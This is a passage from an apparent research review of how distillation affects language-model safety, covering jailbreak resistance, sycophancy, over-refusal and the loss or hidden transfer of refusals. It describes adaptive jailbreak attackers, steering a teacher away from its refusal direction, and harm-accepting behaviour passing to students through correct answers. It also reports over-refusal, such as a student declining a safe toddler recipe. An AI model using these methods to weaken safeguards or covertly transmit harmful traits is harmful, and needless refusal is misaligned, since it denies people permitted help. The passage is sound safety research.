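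For sycophancy, the misleading content was a user suggesting a wrong answer to an MMLU question. The students were Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B and gpt-oss-20b. On questions absent from training, they chose the suggested answer 15.4% of the time on average before training, 11.2% after SFT and 8.1% after On-Policy Consistency Training (OPCT). Some of those answers would have been wrong without the suggestion. The suggestion itself raised the rate by 9.7 points before training, 5.5 after SFT and 2.4 after OPCT. The suggestions in training and testing took similar forms, such as stated opinions and appeals to authority, so this mainly tests the students on new prompts of the same kind.

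For jailbreaks, training used 100 HarmBench requests disguised with roleplay or an invented scenario. The SFT baseline learned to reproduce the teacher's refusal of the plain request. Han and colleagues tested both methods on other HarmBench requests, first with a fixed set of disguises and then with an adaptive attacker, a language model trained separately against each student and given up to 40 attempts per request. In the table, the attack columns give ASR, GPQA tests graduate-level science, and IFEval tests instruction following. All figures are percentages.

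| Student and training | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks | GPQA | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, none | 31.6 | 95 | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, SFT | 0.0 | 16.9 | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, OPCT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, none | 37.8 | 100 | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 4.1 | 12.0 | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
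| Qwen3-8B, OPCT | 0.0 | 1.2 | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, none | 36.2 | 94 | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b, SFT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b, OPCT | 1.1 | 0.0 | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

OPCT and SFT were about equally safe against fixed attacks, and OPCT did better against adaptive ones on both Qwen models. The size of that advantage is uncertain, because the paper's main text gives lower attack success rates for SFT, roughly 12% and 4%. A success rate of zero may also overstate a student's safety, because the attacker learned from the scores of its attempts and had nothing to learn from when the student refused them all.

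After OPCT, Qwen3-8B scored 19 points lower on GPQA and 22 lower on MATH-500, and all three students became worse at following instructions. OPCT's loss has no KL anchor, and the training data contained only harmful requests, so nothing in training protected other skills. SFT often did more damage, but its learning rate was ten times as high. The collapse of gpt-oss-20b under SFT looks like a failed training run, which may also explain that model's ASR of 0%.

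Han and colleagues also tested areas of safety that differed from those in the training data, using SAGE-Eval, a set of questions that call for a safety warning. Only the teacher had the relevant safety fact in its prompt. OPCT improved warnings more than SFT did on two of three post-trained students, and matched it on the third. But SAGE-Eval tests warnings rather than refusals, and the student could confuse the two. When asked for a toddler's snack with whole cherry tomatoes, one OPCT student declined to suggest a recipe, although the teacher was instructed to help and mention the choking risk.

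### Where to draw the line within a subject

A harmless request can be about exactly the same subject as a harmful one. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) study a policy of refusing political manipulation but allowing factual questions about politics, with Qwen3-8B as the main student. For example, the student should explain the role of the Australian Border Force in the country's 2020 refugee policy, but refuse to argue that its enforcement of the policy was malicious and deserves condemnation. Whoever deploys the model decides where to draw this line.

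The method builds on ThinkSafe and chooses the loss according to the type of request.

| Training examples | Source of the replies | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Political requests to refuse | The student, with a hidden instruction to refuse | Cross-entropy |
| Factual counterparts of those requests | The student | Forward KL from the frozen starting model |
| General harmless requests | Another model or the student | Forward KL from the frozen starting model |
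| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | The student | Forward KL from the frozen starting model |

The student thus learns to refuse from hard labels, and the log-probability targets serve only as a KL anchor.

The simplest version made one attempt per request. The student failed to produce an acceptable refusal for 19.88% of requests, so these were left out of the training set, and they may have been the hardest cases. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the failure rate to 0.20%.

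The next table shows results after 12 passes through the data. The paired requests came from an earlier version of the same prompt generator. "Unsafe elsewhere" is the average share of unsafe replies on HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, which cover many subjects.

| Training data for Qwen3-8B | Refused: harmful pair | Refused: harmless pair | Refused: harmless XSTest | Unsafe elsewhere |
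|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 2.0% | 26.3% |
| Political refusals only | 95.6% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| Refusals and general harmless requests | 90.6% | 53.0% | 13.2% | 18.5% |
| The same, with factual counterparts | 87.8% | 4.6% | 13.2% | 18.2% |

Training on political refusals alone almost eliminated unsafe replies on other subjects, but most of this apparent transfer came from the student refusing more requests of every kind. It also refused 70% of XSTest's harmless requests, and once training included general harmless requests, the unsafe rate on other subjects rose most of the way back to its starting level. The comparison is inexact because the refusal-only row uses a different method of filling gaps in the refusal data.

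Adding the factual counterparts cut false refusals on the harmless pairs from 53.0% to 4.6%, but also lowered refusals of the harmful requests by 2.8 points. The drop in false refusals is far larger than the differences between repeated runs, which were at most 6.5 points. XSTest refusals, however, stayed at 13.2%. The pattern was the same for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, where false refusals on the pairs fell from 82.0% to 28.7% while XSTest refusals rose slightly, from 18.0% to 19.2%. The students had learned to distinguish facts from persuasion in politics, but this did not help them with other harmless requests.

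XSTest refusals also depended on which model wrote the anchor's text. In two comparisons after four passes, replacing another model's replies to the general harmless requests with the student's own verified replies reduced refusals from 15.2% to 5.2% and from 25.2% to 4.4%. The frozen model supplied the labels for both sets of replies, so the replacement mainly changed the contexts in which the loss compared the student with the frozen model. Qwen3-8B reasons before it answers, and another model's reasoning may not include the points that would lead Qwen3-8B to refuse. The replacement also modestly raised the unsafe rate on other subjects.

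### General rule or wider coverage

A student that had learned a general rule for refusing would decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones in areas its training never covered. None of the three studies demonstrates both, although memorising prompts can't fully explain some of their results.

After three rounds of ASD, attacks on Qwen succeeded for 20 of the 100 training requests and 22 of the 100 test requests, so its resistance carried over almost fully to new requests. The gap was wider for Llama after seven rounds, with attacks succeeding for 1 training request and 8 test requests, partly because the test sampled plain requests more often. ASD also made refusals more likely in wordings that the student did not normally use. DAT did the opposite, and one sentence made up 99.66% of the 100,000 replies that its Qwen model gave to 100 plain harmful requests. Varied refusals suggest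 that a student has learned more than a template, but its behaviour on XSTest shows that it can still be poor at deciding when to refuse.

Wider coverage in the training data seems to explain the improvement on harmless requests better than a general gain in recognising them. López-Ávila and colleagues reduced XSTest refusals by training on 11,955 generated requests that sound dangerous but are harmless. Ten of the 18 types they generated correspond to XSTest's ten categories of safe prompt, including words with two meanings and figures of speech, so the student could have improved by learning only those categories.

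The tests also share other elements with the training or attack procedures.

| Method | Judge | Source of requests | Disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASD | The same classifier selects training replies and scores the test | Separate datasets | The same five families in training and testing |
| OPCT | The same judge rewards the adaptive attacker and scores the test | HarmBench for both | Roleplay and scenarios in both |
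| Political refusals | WildGuard, a safety classifier, filters training refusals and scores test refusals | Two versions of one generator for the political tests | None in the paired test |

Using the same judge for training and testing is a particular problem for ASD, because the student receives a correction only when the judge calls its reply harmful. If the judge misses a type of harmful answer, training doesn't correct it and the test counts it as safe. The judge also mistakes safe replies for harmful ones. In one case, the student was forced to begin a post recommending payday loans to gambling addicts, but went on to argue that they should never take one. The judge still scored the reply as harmful compliance.

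## When distillation makes the student less safe

Distillation can leave a student less safe than it was before training, even when the training data are a safe model's replies to harmful prompts or contain only harmless questions and answers. If someone has made the teacher harmful, training on its answers to science questions can pass some of that harmfulness to the student. Nearly all the students in these experiments were post-trained models that already refused many harmful requests, so distillation could reduce how often they refused.

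### Training on o1-mini's replies

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to improve refusals in many languages by copying o1-mini, OpenAI's proprietary reasoning model. They sent it about 28,000 prompts from XSafety, a safety dataset in ten languages, and fine-tuned low-rank adapters for three post-trained students on its replies. They then measured attack success rate (ASR) on MultiJail, the benchmark on which multilingual self-distillation had made students safer. The table gives ASR before and after training for languages with a lot of training text available (Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese), a moderate amount (Arabic, Korean and Thai) and little (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese). The overall figure also includes English.

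| Model | Overall | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | 2.6% | 2.8% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 12.5% → 13.9% | 8.6% → 9.2% | 10.2% → 13.8% | 20.2% → 20.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 5.0% → 21.6% | 2.9% → 16.9% | 5.6% → 24.2% | 7.2% → 25.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% → 8.3% | 2.7% → 4.4% | 6.1% → 7.9% | 8.0% → 14.1% |

Gemma became much less safe after distillation. Its attack success rate (ASR) averaged 19.7% over five training runs, so one unlucky run does not explain the result. Qwen's ASR rose slightly but consistently. Llama's ASR averaged 12.7% over four runs, an increase that could be due to chance. In three of those runs, however, Llama gave fewer safe replies than before distillation because more of its replies were invalid (garbled or irrelevant).

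Gemma's ASR rose almost as much in high-resource languages as in low-resource ones, so poor coverage of low-resource languages cannot be the main cause. Comparing these groups does not show whether training in a language makes the model safer in that language, because each group contains one language from the training data and two that were absent. Llama's ASR fell by about 3 points in both Swahili and Javanese, although neither was in the training data. Qwen's ASR rose in both. Before training, 87% of Qwen's Swahili replies were invalid. Training made its replies in both languages more coherent but also more often harmful. Qin and colleagues counted invalid replies as successful attacks in their multilingual tests, which would have hidden this change.

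Training all of Gemma's weights instead of adapters gave a similar ASR of 19.8%. ASR also rose in larger students, by 8.4 points for Llama-2-13b-chat and 6.8 for Gemma-3-12B-IT, but only 0.9 for Qwen3-14B.

### Careful answers and plain refusals

Many of o1-mini's replies were not refusals. Zhang and colleagues used another language model to sort them, and it labelled 57.2% as simple refusals and 33.1% as "boundary" replies, which discuss a sensitive subject closely without becoming harmful. The other 9.7% fitted neither category, and some may have been harmful or irrelevant. When asked whether Hitler had some good ideas, the teacher replied that none of his policies could be separated from his genocidal ideology. After training, Gemma copied the teacher's balanced tone but listed ideas that had appealed to Germans at the time.

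Training on the simple refusals alone gave much better results. ASR fell to 5.9% for Llama and 4.0% for Qwen, both below their starting levels. Gemma ended at 12.0%, still more than twice its starting level, so the boundary replies do not fully explain its loss of safety. The filter also removed the replies that fitted neither category, and it cut the dataset by 43%. Removing the same number of replies at random would have shown how much the smaller dataset mattered.

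Boundary replies could do harm in two ways. They open with a direct answer, so they teach the student to engage with a sensitive prompt at the point where a refusal would normally begin. They are also likely to be longer than simple refusals. Boundary replies make up 37% of the two groups, but if they have 250 tokens each and simple refusals have 30, they supply 83% of the tokens. A loss averaged over tokens would then come mostly from careful discussion, and a small student may learn to discuss the subject without learning where to stop.

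Zhang and colleagues also suggest that distillation magnified the teacher's weaknesses and that the students forgot some of their earlier training. Their mathematics results support the idea of forgetting, since accuracy on GSM8K fell by 4.6 to 7.8 points and removing the boundary replies did little to restore it. The training data contained no ordinary tasks that would have helped preserve this ability. The tests did not cover over-refusal, so the students trained only on simple refusals may have achieved their low ASR partly by refusing harmless requests too.

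OpenAI did not provide log-probabilities for o1-mini, so the students were trained on only one written reply to each prompt. Log-probabilities would have included the teacher's chance of refusing where the written reply was a discussion. They would not have solved the problem of boundary replies, however, because the teacher is more likely to discuss such prompts than to refuse them.

### Harmless instructions and the chat template

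Students can also lose refusals when their training data have nothing to do with safety, much as later mathematics training weakened the refusals SmolLM2 had learned from SafeLM. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* tested this with Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions with written answers. Each of three instruction-tuned students learned from a larger instruction-tuned model in the same family. The loss gave equal weight to the written answer and the teacher's probabilities:

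L = 0.5 · CE(written answer) + 0.5 · KL(teacher || student),

where CE is the ordinary next-token loss.

The researchers trained one version of each student with the model's own chat template, which marks the user's and assistant's turns with special tokens. They trained another version on the same instructions without those tokens, then tested both with the template. Each cell gives the attack success rate (ASR) on SORRY-Bench, then on HarmBench.

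| Student | Before distillation | Trained without chat template | Trained with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.7% / 12.2% | 27.4% / 29.8% | 30.9% / 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 16.0% / 11.6% | 19.2% / 14.3% | 51.4% / 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 36.3% / 17.7% | 34.9% / 17.8% | 41.0% / 30.8% |

With the chat template, all three students became less safe on both benchmarks. Their attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench and JailbreakBench also rose, by 1.5 to 8.3 points. Without the template, the students mostly kept their refusals, except Llama on HarmBench.

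The student also learned the task better with the chat template, as measured by ROUGE-L, which compares an answer's wording with that of a reference answer. Scores rose from 20–22 to about 29–30 with the template, but only to about 24–25 without it. Using the template for half of the examples gave Gemma over 90% of the ROUGE-L gain and about two-thirds of the rise in SORRY-Bench ASR. A developer who looked only at the task score would miss the loss of safety. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues that papers on distillation should report which of the teacher's abilities the student lost, including its judgement of when to refuse.

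Training without the chat template protects refusals less well than the table suggests. With the template also left out at test time, the Gemma student trained this way had a SORRY-Bench ASR of 41.0%, compared with 19.9% for the starting model. The figures were 50.6% and 35.2% for Llama, and 57.7% and 44.9% for Qwen. Much of the damage therefore seems to depend on prompting the model in the format used in training. An ordinary chat product puts every message into the chat template, so its users would rarely see the problem, but anyone who downloads the model can prompt it in another format.

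In another test, the researchers gave the teacher and student different templates. Gemma's SORRY-Bench ASR was 18.3% when only the student had the chat template, 16.9% when only the teacher had it, and 51.4% when both did. The researchers concluded that the student's template is the main cause of the damage, but these results suggest that the cause is using the chat template for both models. Students with a different template from their teacher may have stayed safer simply because they learned less from the teacher.

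The researchers also measured how training changed the refusal direction, which separates harmful from harmless prompts inside the models. Without the chat template, the direction barely changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.97 before and after training. With the template, the similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. This fits the ASR results, but the harmless prompts came from Dolly, which was also the training data. The direction could have rotated because the students represented Dolly prompts differently, even if they represented harmful prompts as before.

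### Log-probabilities compared with text

Zhang and colleagues originally expected log-probabilities to work better than text, but they cite evidence of the opposite from *To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous manuscript that was under review for ICLR 2026. In their summary, distillation from either text or logits can make a student less safe, and logits do more damage, "+50% compared to black box". The summary attributes the damage to greater uncertainty about individual tokens and to drift in meaning. It is unclear whether the 50% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. Zhang and colleagues later describe the greater harm from logits as proven, which is too strong a conclusion from one manuscript under review.

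The template study allows a partial check because its researchers also trained students on Dolly's written answers alone. The table compares those students with the distilled ones, all trained with the chat template. Each cell again gives ASR on SORRY-Bench, then on HarmBench.

| Student | Written answers only | Written answers and log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.7% / 22.5% | 30.9% / 39.8% |
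| Gemma-2-2B-IT | 53.2% / 13.3% | 51.4% / 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 41.7% / 31.9% | 41.0% / 30.8% |

Adding log-probabilities made Llama much less safe on HarmBench, made little difference to Qwen, and had mixed effects on Gemma. Training without the chat template gave the same pattern for Llama and Qwen. The Gemma comparison is unreliable in that setting because the paper gives two SORRY-Bench figures, 28.7% and 17.8%, for the student trained on written answers. These results do not support a general rule that log-probabilities do more harm. They also do not test the manuscript's claim directly, because the written answers came from the dataset, not the teacher.

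The choice of divergence also affected ASR. With the chat template, Llama's HarmBench ASR was 39.8% with forward KL, 26.6% with reverse KL and 26.4% with a combination of the two. Gemma's SORRY-Bench ASR was 51.4%, 41.3% and 38.1% respectively. For Qwen, forward and reverse KL were within two points of each other on both benchmarks. The students trained with reverse KL had slightly higher ROUGE-L scores, so learning less of the task does not explain why they were safer. Reverse KL only weakly pushes the student towards tokens it rarely uses, which may have preserved more of the student's original behaviour.

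Training with the chat template gave a higher attack success rate than training without it under every divergence tested. Changing the KL direction can reduce the damage but does not remove it.

### A medical student trained on harmless answers

Jahan and Sun (2025), in *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, found a larger loss of safety in medicine. They trained the student, LLaMA-3 8B, using only the text of 25,000 answers to harmless medical questions from the teacher, a medical model called Meditron-7B. They call the student a base model but don't say whether it had already been instruction-tuned.

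On 50 harmful medical requests, the trained student gave unsafe replies to 86%, compared with 66% for the teacher and 46% for the student before training. On 5,000 machine-written variations, the figures were 65%, 49% and 48%. The larger test confirms that training made the student less safe, but the increase in unsafe replies was 17 percentage points rather than 40.

The teacher was not reliably safe, and the two measures of its behaviour conflict. Jahan and Sun report that it gave a substantive answer to only seven of the 50 requests (14%), but their safety classifier labelled 33 of its replies unsafe, so at least 26 replies counted as both abstentions and unsafe. If the student was a true base model, its starting unsafe rate of 46% is also hard to interpret. Such a model may ramble, and learning to answer questions clearly could raise that rate even if the model had rarely refused before.

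It is unclear how much of the damage came from copying Meditron. Training moved the student further from the teacher by one similarity measure and slightly closer by another. Jahan and Sun did not train a student on human-written answers to the same questions. In the template study, students trained on written answers without a teacher also became less safe, so learning to answer harmless questions directly may explain much of the medical result.

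The unsafe rate was 76% after training on 5,000 answers and 86% after 10,000. In another comparison, it was 68% after training on 1,000 answers to PubMedQA questions and 84% after more than 20,000 answers to MedQA questions. The second comparison changes both the amount and the source of the data, but the unsafe rate was higher than the starting model's even after training on only 1,000 harmless answers.

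### How much of a harmful teacher's behaviour is transferred

In the experiments so far, the teacher was an ordinary released model. In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) deliberately weakened a teacher's refusals and measured how much of the change reached a student through harmless text. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, both already safety-tuned, and each student started from the same model as its teacher.

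To weaken the teacher, they pushed its internal activity away from the refusal direction, the reverse of the steering that SafeSteer uses. They called the strength of the push α, where more negative values suppress refusals more. The steered teacher then answered 1,000 harmless prompts, and the student trained on those answers with the ordinary next-token loss. A control student trained on the unsteered teacher's answers to the same prompts. The transfer ratio is

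τ = (ASR of student − ASR of control student) / (ASR of steered teacher − ASR of unsteered teacher).

A ratio of 0 means the student acquired none of the teacher's increase in harmful answers, and a ratio of 1 means the student acquired all of it. For the most strongly steered Qwen teacher, the ratio is τ = (60 − 6)/(92 − 4) = 0.61. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 JailbreakBench requests.

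| Steering strength α | Llama teacher | Qwen teacher | Llama student | Qwen student | τ for Llama | τ for Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (control) | 1% | 4% | 2% | 6% | – | – |
| −0.10 | 14% | 23% | 1% | 12% | −0.08 | 0.32 |
| −0.15 | 45% | 59% | 5% | 25% | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| −0.20 | 94% | 83% | 25% | 41% | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| −0.25 | 97% | 92% | 33% | 60% | 0.32 | 0.61 |

The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher was answering almost every harmful request, whereas the Qwen student became steadily less safe as the steering grew stronger. König and colleagues suggest that Llama's safety training is harder to disturb. Because the same value of α does not weaken both teachers equally, comparing students whose teachers had similar ASRs is fairer. A Llama teacher with an ASR of 94% produced a student with an ASR of 25%, while a Qwen teacher at 92% produced a student at 60%. The models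 still differ in this comparison, but two models are too few to link the difference to the strength of their safety training.

Training on ordinary answers had little effect by itself in the control students. This does not establish that the refusal direction was responsible, because steering the teacher in a random direction might also have changed its text in ways that made the student less safe. König and colleagues recommend random steering as a further control. A steered teacher may also give fewer warnings or sound more eager to help, in which case the change would be visible in the training text.

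### Imprinting through correct answers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used stricter controls and students whose base models differed from the teacher's and sometimes came from another model family. They studied harmful choices instead of refusals. In one test, an AI system that manages a delivery fleet can halve delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. They measured harm avoidance, the share of such cases in which the model chooses the option that protects people.

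Copies of Qwen3-32B, a post-trained model, were trained on 22 scenarios, one to accept harm and another to avoid it. Harm avoidance was 50.6% in the original, 24.9% in the harm-accepting copy and 56.3% in the harm-avoiding copy. A control copy, trained on text in the same format but unrelated to safety, stayed close to the original at 48.6%. Compliance with harmful requests did not change significantly in any copy.

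The original and the two altered teachers then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every teacher, including the control, had answered correctly at least once, and trained students on the correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 31.0% on harm avoidance after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 58.7% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For Granite-4.1-8B, the figures were 28.1% and 51.5%. Because the questions and the selection rule were the same, differences in subject or accuracy cannot easily explain these gaps. The effect was weaker and less consistent when the teachers came from a Mistral model.

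Refusals did not weaken when the choices changed. The Qwen student of the harm-accepting teacher had a HarmBench ASR of 20.5%, compared with 21.0% for the student of the original teacher, and it complied with fewer SORRY-Bench requests. A refusal benchmark would therefore not have revealed this problem.

To find what transmitted the effect, Tang and Yen looked for divergence tokens, the positions where one teacher's most likely next token matches the text and the other teacher's does not. These made up about 2% of positions and included ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Leaving them out of the loss reduced the gap in harm avoidance from 27.7 to 19.6 points for Qwen and from 23.5 to 9.5 for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random positions did not consistently narrow it. A gap also remained after another model paraphrased the answers, so filtering the text for suspicious words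 is unlikely to be enough.

The effect also appeared when the students wrote the answers and the teacher only scored their tokens, using reverse KL. The gap was 7.4 points for Qwen and 9.1 for Granite, much smaller than with teacher-written text. The questions also differed, so the comparison is inexact, but it does not support the idea that a teacher's probabilities always do more harm than its text.

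Tang and Yen then tried to repair the students with further training on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, comparing supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each cell gives harm avoidance (higher is safer), then HarmBench ASR (lower is safer).

| Student and its teacher | No repair | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 45.6% / 21.0% | 3.1% / 60.0% | 52.1% / 7.0% |
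| Qwen2.5-7B, harm-accepting | 31.0% / 20.5% | 3.5% / 60.0% | 39.3% / 4.0% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, original | 44.7% / 9.0% | 7.6% / 64.5% | 72.5% / 0.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, harm-accepting | 28.1% / 7.0% | 4.1% / 61.0% | 65.5% / 0.5% |

SFT on safety data made every student far less safe, the same effect as with o1-mini's replies but more severe. DPO improved both measures, but the students of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than those of the original teacher. The gap narrowed from 16.6 to 7.0 points for Granite, but only from 14.6 to 12.8 for Qwen. DPO also made Granite more cautious when only property was at risk. The original teacher's Granite student put the task first in 69% of these cases, down from 86%.

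### What a KL anchor or harmful prompts might prevent

None of these studies tested a KL anchor, which would probably have helped more in some than in others. For the students of o1-mini, an anchor on ordinary prompts might have preserved accuracy in mathematics. It would not have stopped them from copying boundary replies, because those were answers to the safety prompts. Adding more harmful prompts would not have helped either unless the replies were better. Filtering the replies, which Zhang and colleagues did test, addresses the cause more directly.

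When training on harmless data weakens refusals, adding harmful prompts is a more promising remedy. The student could learn the task from its teacher while a frozen copy of the starting model supplies log-probability targets on the harmful prompts. The template study left out safety data to isolate the effect of formatting, and Jahan and Sun propose training on refusals alongside the task but do not test this. The closest evidence comes from the Ref-Teacher experiments on clean mathematics data. There, a base model that learned mathematics and refusals together ended up slightly safer than one that learned refusals first, even when the refusals were written text instead of log-probability targets.

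A harmful teacher is harder to guard against, because its influence arrives through the same answers that teach the task. Suppose the loss adds forward KL from the teacher T to λ times forward KL from the starting model R, on the same text. The student with the lowest loss is then

S = (T + λR) / (1 + λ).

With λ = 1, a token that has a probability of 0.80 under the teacher and 0.30 under the starting model ends at 0.55. The anchor halves every change the teacher would have made, including the useful ones. Applying it only at divergence tokens would preserve more of what the student learns about the task. But a large gap remained when Tang and Yen left those tokens out, so other positions must also contribute to the effect.
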